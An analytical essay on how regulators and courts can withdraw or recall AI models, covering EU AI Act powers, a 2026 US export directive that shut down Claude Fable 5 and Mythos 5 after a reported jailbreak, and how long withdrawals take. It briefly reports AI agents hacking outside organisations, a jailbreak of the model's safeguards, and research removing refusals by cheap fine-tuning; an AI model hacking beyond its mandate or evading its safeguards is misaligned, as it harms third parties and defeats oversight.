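The provider normally gets a chance to respond before an authority orders a measure. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that model providers have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's general product rules, which allow at least ten working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the company comments afterwards.

Fining a provider takes longer. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's evidence. If a provider refused to withdraw a flawed snapshot, the snapshot could therefore remain in use for well over a month before any fine, counting the ten working days, the 21 days and the time officials need to write both decisions.

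The procedural rules let the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. There must be an apparent infringement of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The rules set no minimum waiting period. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

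A provider could challenge an interim ban by arguing that a procedural regulation can't create a power to take a model off the market. The Commission adopted the rules under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set out procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim bans. The Commission also needs an infringement before it can act, and a company can follow every rule and still release a model with a dangerous flaw. But the provider of a systemic-risk model has to reduce serious risks, so leaving a known flaw in service would probably be an infringement.

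### What the Commission has done since August

The European Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Providers had to obey the rules from August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only talk to them. The Commission still calls these informal talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the formal powers when talks are not enough.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the power to request a withdrawal. Article 93 is the same in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 as in the original Act. The Omnibus did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, until December 2027. For high-risk systems that are part of a regulated product, the rules now start in August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

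In answers published before the Omnibus passed, the European Commission said the Act will apply only from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that reached the market before 2 August 2025. These include GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until October 2027, so the Commission will have no clear power to have them withdrawn for most of the time they remain available.

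The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, worked with the providers directly and is more likely to have the date right.

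On 11 September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By then, 76 days had passed since Anthropic disclosed its first incidents, and the Commission was still gathering information. The Commission might have moved faster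 if a flaw had been harming people every day.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt whether the Act covers the incident under investigation, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. That argument could protect a company whose unreleased model misbehaves in a test, but it would be much weaker for a snapshot that customers already use. As of early December, the Commission had not publicly requested that any provider withdraw or recall a model.

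### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the "withdrawal" and "recall" of an AI system, but Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies these words to a model. The Act treats models and systems as different things, and a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which marks the Omnibus amendments, shows that both definitions still cover only systems.

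The simplest solution is to apply the definitions to models by analogy. Withdrawal would then mean preventing a model in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall would mean getting a model back from those who already have it, taking it out of service, or disabling it.

The difference between withdrawal and recall nearly disappears when the provider serves the model through its own API. Customers have no copy to return, and each answer they receive is arguably a new supply of the model, so a provider that stops serving the model has both withdrawn and recalled it. But the Commission's power concerns the EU market, so the provider could block European customers and keep serving the same snapshot elsewhere. A European company might still reach it through an American subsidiary.

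Article 93 is harder to apply to resellers, because its requests go to providers. When AWS sells Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic is still the provider, because it developed the model and markets it under its own name. The Act also has rules for distributors, but defines them as companies that make AI *systems* available, so a cloud company that only passes on a model may not be one. The Commission would probably have to ask Anthropic to get AWS to act. A fine requires intent or negligence, so if AWS then took three weeks, Anthropic could argue that the delay involved neither. A deadline for emergency removals in Anthropic's contract with AWS would help both Anthropic and the Commission.

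Withdrawal and recall differ most for downloaded weights. A developer can withdraw such a model by removing the download page. It can't make people delete the copies they already have, but the system definition of a recall covers any measure "aiming to" achieve a return or shutdown. A public warning and a request to delete the files might be enough, so a provider could comply with a recall while much of the model's use continued.

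The Commission can avoid most of these problems by writing a precise request. It could list the snapshot names, the platforms and the time by which calls to the model from the EU must fail, instead of asking Anthropic to "recall" the model.

### When a company that fine-tunes becomes a provider

A customer that fine-tunes a model usually does not become its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission's guidelines make an exception if the customer's training uses more than one-third of the computing that went into the original model. Customers often can't find out the original model's figure because many providers keep it secret. In that case, according to the law firm Freshfields, the customer compares the computing used in its own training with one-third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, or one-third of 10<sup>23</sup>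 if it is not.

Hardly any business customer will reach that level. A common estimate of training computing is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose an insurance company fine-tunes a systemic-risk model with 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of letters. The fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than 500,000 times as many.

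The Commission therefore can't send the insurance company an Article 93 request about its fine-tuned model. It can send one to the original provider, but the Act does not specify whether a request to withdraw a base model covers its fine-tuned versions. It probably does, because the Commission set the threshold high on the grounds that most fine-tuning does not create a new model. By that reasoning, the insurer's version is legally still the original model. A company above the threshold would be the provider of its own modified model, and the Commission would need to deal with that company separately.

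The threshold is based on how much computing a modification uses, which is a poor guide to danger. Lermen and Rogers-Smith removed most of a model's refusals with only a small amount of training. A customer who did the same would stay far below one-third of the computing used to train the original model, so the rules for model providers would not apply to that customer. If the customer builds the model into a product, though, other parts of the Act may apply to that product.

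A company that builds an AI system on someone else's model can also start a case itself by complaining that the provider has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the complaint form. A bank that found a serious flaw in its pinned snapshot and got no answer from the provider could use the form.

### The American export directive

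In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered that foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, be cut off from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used export law, which normally controls what companies send abroad but also covers "deemed exports", in which a company inside the United States shares controlled technology with a foreigner.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm's analysis does not name the statute, which is most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the regulations that implement it, the department can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular product. In August 2022, the department used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips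 to China.

If the directive rests on that Act, the Act explains why it took effect at once. A letter of this kind applies as soon as the company receives it. The Act exempts the department from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments, and from most of the ordinary court review of agency decisions. Wilful violations can lead to prison sentences of up to 20 years, so few companies would keep a model running while their lawyers debated whether the order was valid.

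The directive also reached further along the supply chain than an Article 93 request would. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their internal tools, automated workflows and fallback settings, and to check whether another platform was still passing requests to them. If a company's own software let a foreign employee use one of the models, the company itself might be breaking the law. So customers and resellers had their own legal reasons to stop, regardless of their contracts with Anthropic.

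One good reason to doubt that export law is suitable for withdrawing models is that a customer who uses a model through an API never receives the weights. In advisory opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department has generally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. The government could reply that a model's answers can contain controlled technology, such as details of how to attack a computer system, but that would support blocking certain answers more than blocking every foreigner from the whole model. Anthropic complied the same day, so no court had considered the question before the models went offline.

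Export law also restricts access by nationality, which has little to do with whether a model is safe. The directive would have allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but not a British hospital. The models became unavailable to everyone only because Anthropic did not try to separate users by nationality. A provider that had already checked its customers' nationalities could have obeyed the same order and kept a flawed model available to Americans.

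Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticises the lack of a binding framework with a clear process. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The directive also cut off some allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical computer systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found the move "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

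The directive's speed is an argument for having an emergency power, though not necessarily this one. The government believed it had found a dangerous flaw, and it had the models offline within hours. No other American legal power could clearly have done that. But Congress could write an emergency power that concerned unsafe models directly and required the government to give its reasons.

### What the states can do

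California and New York have both passed laws on advanced AI models, but neither law as enacted lets an official order a model withdrawn.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. So if a developer had promised to withdraw a model under certain conditions and then didn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty but couldn't ask for the model to be shut down.

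New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which might have given the state a basis for demanding a withdrawal. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to California's.

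These laws can still speed up a withdrawal indirectly. A report that reaches the state within 24 or 72 hours gives officials time to warn the public or alert the federal government.

### Asking a court to stop a company

A judge can order a company to stop an unlawful activity even if no AI law mentions withdrawal. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco for such an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and list five practices they consider unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

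*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes a suit that mainly seeks to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Even a complete victory might therefore leave today's pinned snapshots running.

The groups must show that they can sue, because California lets private plaintiffs use this law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023, the state's supreme court ruled that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time to deal with the practice it is challenging. The groups must also show that the practices are unlawful or unfair, which is harder. No American statute plainly forbids training a more capable model, and a judge may prefer to leave such a large question to Congress.

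Courts can act quickly when harm is imminent. A California judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two, and a longer one after a hearing. But an appeal could delay enforcement. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order that forces a defendant to change the existing situation, while an order that only forbids something usually stays in force. A ban on releasing a new model would therefore probably remain in force during the appeal, but an order to switch off a model that thousands of businesses already use might be suspended.

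An injunction binds the companies it names and people who knowingly help them evade it. AWS and Microsoft run copies of the defendants' models but are not defendants in this case. Google is a defendant and also resells Claude. A plaintiff who wanted a model withdrawn everywhere would do better to name the resellers too.

State governments can also go to court. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law and wants equitable relief, which can include injunctions. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models as part of settlements. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. That case was about improperly used data and followed a long investigation, so it is a poor precedent for an emergency.

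### Britain and China

Britain has no law that lets a regulator withdraw a general-purpose model because it is dangerous. Its AI Security Institute tests models but can't order a company to do anything.

The nearest British power belongs to the data protection regulator, which can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. The company normally doesn't have to comply until the time for an appeal has passed, but in an urgent case the regulator can demand action after 24 hours. Italy used the EU version of this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. OpenAI blocked Italian users almost immediately and restored the service on 28 April, after making changes. Data protection law can stop a model quickly, but only if the flaw involves personal data, so it would not normally cover a jailbreak that helps people write malware.

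Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to restrict access to an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act. This power could affect a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share content, but not a model that a bank uses internally. In January 2026 the European Commission used the EU's comparable law for online platforms, the Digital Services Act, to open an investigation into X over its Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

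China's rules are more direct. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that an organisation develops and uses without offering them to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The authorities can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. The internet regulator can have other companies block access to services run from abroad. Suspending a service would not remove weights that people have already downloaded. This is a large gap because China's leading developers publish many of their models.

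### How the powers compare

| Power | Who can order it | Finding needed | Speed | Copies reached | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU request to withdraw or recall | European Commission | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Normally at least 10 working days, less if urgent | Copies on the EU market, through the provider | EU courts |
| EU interim measures | European Commission | Apparent infringement and urgent risk of serious damage | No minimum period | Copies on the EU market, through the provider | EU courts |
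| US export directive | Commerce Department | National security concern, with no public finding required | Same day | Any copy that a foreign national could use | Mainly within the department, with limited court review |
| California injunction | A judge | Unlawful or unfair business practice | Days for a temporary order, otherwise months or more | Copies that the named companies control | Higher state courts |
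| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Nobody | None, as there is no such power | Not applicable | None | Not applicable |
| UK data protection order | Data protection regulator | Breach of data protection law | 24 hours if urgent | Copies that process the personal data concerned | Tribunal |
| China's generative AI measures | Internet regulator and other authorities | Serious violation or refusal to correct one | No fixed period | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Administrative review or a lawsuit |

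The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A provider could probably also challenge the request to withdraw a model, since ignoring it can lead to a fine. The provider would have to ask the court separately to suspend the request, because filing an EU lawsuit does not suspend it automatically. In China, too, an authority's order generally stays in force during an appeal.

### Proposals for a new American power

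Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules two days before the June directive. According to Just Security, he wanted a qualified third party to test advanced models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he went further and outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. The legislation would also require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

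Most of these powers would take effect before a model had any customers. A flawed model is easiest to stop then, because nobody has pinned, resold or fine-tuned it. But testing will miss some flaws, and the government would still need a lawful way to deal with those after release.

Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Mills, companies could face penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a year-long violation would cost about $91 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue might tolerate that more easily than the $300 million it could face under the EU's 3% rule.

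Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. The objection has some force against mandatory assessments and outside evaluators, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is weaker against a power to withdraw released models, because that power would threaten the companies with the most customers.

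Companies could still use a withdrawal power against their competitors. Concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the June directive, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Just Security. Amazon resells Claude but also sells its own Nova models. Its warning may have been sincere, and a reseller is well placed to find flaws. But a law that lets officials act on such a warning should require them to disclose who gave it, test the claim on other companies' models, and give the provider a hearing within days of the shutdown.

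## The worldwide shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The June 2026 export directive led to the clearest known case of an emergency withdrawal across several resellers. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, and had withdrawn both by that Friday night. Fable 5 had been on general sale through Anthropic's own apps and API, Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, Google Cloud and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, had gone only to a small group of security partners.

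### A day of argument before the order

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night about the jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called again at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

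Anthropic let that deadline pass, and the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, later explaining that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Anthropic therefore had more than four hours' warning before the order. Its engineers may have used that time to prepare, though nobody has reported whether they did. Chief executive Dario Amodei and other staff kept talking to officials after learning that export rules were coming, so some of the delay may have been unrelated to the technical work.

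### When access ended on each platform

The monitoring service IsDown keeps timestamped copies of notices from companies' public status pages. Its *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) logged Anthropic's notice at 00:50 UTC on 13 June (8:50 p.m. on 12 June in the eastern United States). IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) logged the AWS notice 36 minutes later. GitHub (2026) added a note dated 12 June to its launch announcement.

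These are the times when someone posted a notice, and access may have ended earlier or later. The table lists them separately from the one reported cut-off time.

| Where customers used the models | Public information | Eastern time | Time after the directive | Notice or cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API and claude.ai | Anthropic announced that it had suspended both models | 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | 3 h 29 min | Notice |
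| Amazon Bedrock | AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions | 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | 4 h 5 min | Notice |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub announced the suspension of Fable 5 in all Copilot products | 12 June, no hour given | Unknown | Notice |
| Microsoft Foundry | No dated notice | Unknown | Unknown | Neither |
| Google Cloud | No entry in the release notes | Unknown | Unknown | Neither |
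| No platform specified | Axios reported that users had lost Fable 5 | 12 June, by about 10 p.m. | About 4 h 40 min | Cut-off |

The AWS notice is the best evidence about a reseller, because Anthropic cannot switch off the models on Bedrock itself. But AWS announced only that Anthropic had asked it to do so, not when customers' requests stopped working. The job was also smaller than "all regions" suggests, because at launch AWS offered Fable 5 on Bedrock in only two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. AWS also sold the model through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic could switch it off itself.

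Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft Foundry too. Unlike GitHub, Microsoft did not add a suspension note to its launch post. Google Cloud's release notes recorded the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June but never its removal. Both platforms must have lost the model at some point, because on 30 June Anthropic promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

Companies further down the chain posted their own notices over the next several hours. The document and project tool Notion disabled Fable 5 at 3:04 a.m. on 13 June, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The log doesn't include a time zone, but if it uses UTC, that was 11:04 p.m. Eastern on 12 June. Netlify, which hosts websites and passes developers' requests on to AI companies, reported failing requests at 4:25 a.m. Eastern, 11 hours after the directive (Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026)).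 By then the model had been off for at least six hours, if Axios is right. A late notice leaves customers puzzled for longer, but it doesn't keep the withdrawn model in use.

### Running sessions and the switch to Opus 4.8

The technology site Noqta (2026) reported that sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, that new sessions started on Claude Opus 4.8 or another available model, and that API requests to Fable 5 failed. Noqta's account is second-hand, but the incident reports from Netlify and from GitLab, a platform for software developers, support the part about failed requests.

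Fable 5 already had a fallback to Opus 4.8 for requests that its safeguards blocked. Anthropic said at launch that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. During the shutdown, Anthropic evidently did not extend the fallback to every API request, so whether a customer's product kept working depended on the company that had built it.

Notion users who had chosen Fable 5 for their personal agent lost it, while custom agents set up to use Fable 5 moved to Opus 4.8. The software company Cosmic also moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 automatically. GitLab had no such fallback. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) reports that everyone who selected Fable 5 in the company's chat tool got an error and had to choose another model by hand. The failed requests kept error rates high across the service until engineers removed Fable 5.

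A replacement model also needs enough computing capacity for the extra traffic. Anthropic reported elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 02:03 UTC, 73 minutes after announcing the suspension, according to IsDown's status history (2026). Anthropic gave no cause. Customers who had just moved from Fable 5 may have caused the errors, but the same history lists errors on various Opus models on several other days that week.

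### How the models came back

The models stayed off for more than two weeks and then returned in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls on both models.

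| Date | What came back |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 on Anthropic's own platforms |
| 1 July, by 2:50 a.m. Eastern | Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, in part |
| 1 July | Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot |
| No published date | Fable 5 on Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud |

Amazon Bedrock may have restored Fable 5 before Anthropic's own platforms did, although Anthropic's announcement suggested that the clouds would follow. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy got an answer from the model at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on 1 July, which was 2:50 a.m. Eastern. Build Fast with AI (2026) put the return on Anthropic's own services at 3:31 p.m. Eastern, almost 13 hours later. That time is doubtful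 because Bove's article was already reporting restored access at 12:20 p.m., and 3:31 p.m. may be when Anthropic posted an announcement.

Bedrock's recovery was uneven. The model was active in five regions, but not in Stockholm. In the test, only requests routed through AWS's US regions worked. The global route returned errors, and a newer interface called Mantle reported in all five regions that the model did not exist. AWS's launch post on 9 June had included two code samples for Fable 5, one for Mantle and one for the global route, so anyone who had copied either would probably still have been getting errors at that hour.

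GitHub announced the return to Copilot at 8:32 p.m. on 1 July, according to a copy of its post on TraeAI (2026), which doesn't state a time zone. Notion closed its incident the same day, after almost 19 days. Netlify had marked its incident "resolved" on 15 June, when nobody could use Fable 5, so a "resolved" status is poor evidence that a model is back.

Cosmic told customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) that agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 would stay there unless someone switched them back. If other companies did the same, use of Fable 5 would have recovered more slowly than access to it.

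### What customers lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably includes everyone who could have selected the model, and far fewer people could have built anything on it in three days. GitLab classed its own errors as severity 3, and Pulsetic lists Notion's incident as minor.

Some people did lose work. A writer at the hardware site ServeTheHome was using Fable 5 in a software development workflow that was making solid progress until the shutdown stopped it. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate on the same job. A fallback model can keep a product running without being able to finish the withdrawn model's work.

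Security teams complained most loudly. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many companies with access were using it to look for software vulnerabilities. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that defenders have limited time to prepare before attackers make full use of such models, and that the restriction shortened that time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also reports that more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration on 14 June asking it to lift the ban.

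Obeying the directive literally, by barring only foreign nationals, might have caused other problems. Gloster pointed out that security and technology companies depend on foreign engineers and researchers, so such a ban can split teams and push people towards workarounds that are harder to see. On that view, a complete shutdown was at least easier to carry out and check.

The reaction abroad could make future withdrawals harder. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Governments that take this warning seriously may prefer models they can run on their own machines. An American export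 order could not shut those copies down, but neither could a provider that had found a real flaw.

### Whether the finding justified a recall

Anthropic argued that the finding was too small to justify withdrawing a commercial model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor and already known, and said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside companies had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, hardly any company could release a new advanced model.

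The administration was more concerned about what the model could do without its safeguards. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, so the government did not consider the others a national security threat. By that reasoning, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model's, because someone might widen it. This is a sensible worry about a model three days after its release, but the government has published no evidence that the technique led to anything more dangerous. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that they could do everything in the Amazon report.

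Semafor, as cited by Nolan, reported that the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would have made the case for a shutdown much stronger. But Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Amazon has not publicly defended or opposed a recall. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks and that Amazon keeps those discussions private. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a shutdown could hurt it, but it also sells competing models.

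Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, is one of the few outside experts known to have read the Amazon report, which Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report warranted, because the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. Josh Kamdjou, head of the email security company Sublime Security, also saw no need to restrict Mythos yet, but thought that later models might be capable enough to justify it. He stressed the large gap between understanding a vulnerability and carrying out an attack with it.

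The two sides also disagree about how the order came about. White House adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. Anthropic complains that it got a 90-minute ultimatum with no details. Both accounts can be true. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

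Anthropic was probably right about the severity of the finding. Still, a short voluntary pause would have caused little disruption, because almost nobody depended on the model yet, and it would have given both sides time to run the tests they ran later. But a provider can't judge a threat that nobody will describe to it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government. If he is right, officials may hear about the next flaw later than they did this one.

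### Why an older model would be harder to withdraw

The shutdown is good evidence that neither a notice period nor a reseller's control of the servers has to cause a long delay. Anthropic normally promises 60 days' notice, and AWS promises at least 12 months of availability in its published rules for Bedrock models of that age, but neither promise prevented the shutdown. On Bedrock, Anthropic could only ask AWS to shut the models down, and AWS announced the request within about four hours of the directive.

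But AWS had unusually strong reasons to agree. The government had issued a legal order, which AWS cited in the first words of its notice. Amazon, its parent company, had also reported the jailbreak, so Anthropic did not need to convince AWS that the matter was worth discussing. A model provider acting on its own test results would have neither advantage.

The models were also new, which made them much easier to withdraw. Any customer who had put the name `claude-fable-5` in a program had technically pinned a snapshot, but few can have tested it properly. AWS was still rolling out access account by account. At launch, Bedrock customers could give the required consent to data sharing only by sending a command, because AWS had not yet built a settings page for it. GitHub left Fable 5 off for business customers until an administrator enabled it. TechRepublic reported that Microsoft's lawyers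 were still reviewing the model's data rules on 11 June, the day before the shutdown, so Microsoft had not yet cleared it for general use by its own staff. The bank in the earlier example, which needs four weeks for testing and validation, could not have approved it either.

Customers could also return to an older model. Opus 4.8 had been on Google Cloud since 28 May, and many of the people who tried Fable 5 must have been using Opus or another Claude model the week before. Going back to a familiar model is easier than moving to an unknown one, but it helps only if the older model does not share the flaw. If Anthropic had found a dangerous tendency that came from a training method used for both models, it would have had to withdraw the older one as well. Withdrawing a model that businesses have used for a year is also harder, because by then many of them have written their prompts around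 it and switched off whatever they used before.

There is no sign that customers could fine-tune Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The launch announcements from AWS and Microsoft do not mention fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning services Google Cloud announced in May and June were for its own Gemini models. Even if a platform had allowed fine-tuning from the first day, customers would have had barely three days to prepare their data, train a version and deploy it. Anthropic therefore probably had no customer fine-tunes to find or switch off, whereas a provider withdrawing a model such as GPT-4o would have to do this for hundreds of customers.

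## Measuring how long a withdrawal takes and what shortens it

Fable 5 went offline within hours partly because few customers had built anything on it. To estimate the time for an older model, a provider can divide the model's use into groups that will stop at different times, such as customers on an alias and customers with fine-tuned versions. For each group *i*, it needs the group's share of the model's traffic, *p*<sub>i</sub>, and the number of days until that traffic stops, *t*<sub>i</sub>. The mean withdrawal time is then

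mean = *p*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>n</sub>*t*<sub>n</sub>

The 95% point is the first day by which the groups that have stopped account for at least 95% of the traffic on the day of the decision.

The mean measures total exposure. If each group's traffic stays steady until it stops and the mean is 30 days, the flawed model will answer as many more requests as it normally answers in 30 days. The 95% point measures how long the slow customers take. The slowest group sets this point by itself if it has 6% of the traffic, but has no effect on it with 4%, even if the group stays for years.

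### A worked example

The shares and times in this table are invented, and each group leaves on its last permitted day.

| Group | Share of traffic | Days until it stops | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an alias | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Pinned on the provider's API | 25% | 60 | 15.0 |
| Buys from a reseller | 25% | 183 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuned or awaiting approval | 10% | 270 | 27.0 |
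| All use | 100% | | 88.2 |

The mean time to withdrawal is about 88 days. Only 90% of use has stopped by day 183, and 95% by day 270. Resellers account for more than half of the exposure but only a quarter of the traffic.

If an emergency order stopped everyone except the last group in 0.2 days, or about five hours, the mean would fall to 0.9 × 0.2 + 27 = 27.2 days, but the 95% point would still be day 270. The provider could truthfully announce that it had cut exposure by more than two-thirds, even though the withdrawal would take just as long as before. If the last group had 5% of the traffic instead of 10%, the 95% point would drop from nine months to five hours. Because a small change in the shares can move the 95% point so far, a provider should publish both numbers and say who is still using the model.

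Following good engineering advice can lengthen the mean time. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists calling a model by an alias as a code defect and tells developers always to name a fixed version. If half of the alias customers in the example did so, the mean would rise to about 100 days.

Traffic is also the wrong weight for some flaws. An attacker who knows a jailbreak will go to any platform still selling the flawed snapshot, so the important date is when the last platform closes it to new customers. For a flaw that harms honest users, the mean is more useful, and the provider can adjust it for how much harm each group suffers. If a request in the last group did three times as much harm as a request elsewhere, that group would contribute 81 days instead of 27.

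### Data that no single company has

A provider knows most about usage of its own API. Anthropic offers its direct customers usage records, which suggests it can see which of them still use an old model. It can't see why, so it can't tell a customer waiting for a committee from one who never read the withdrawal email.

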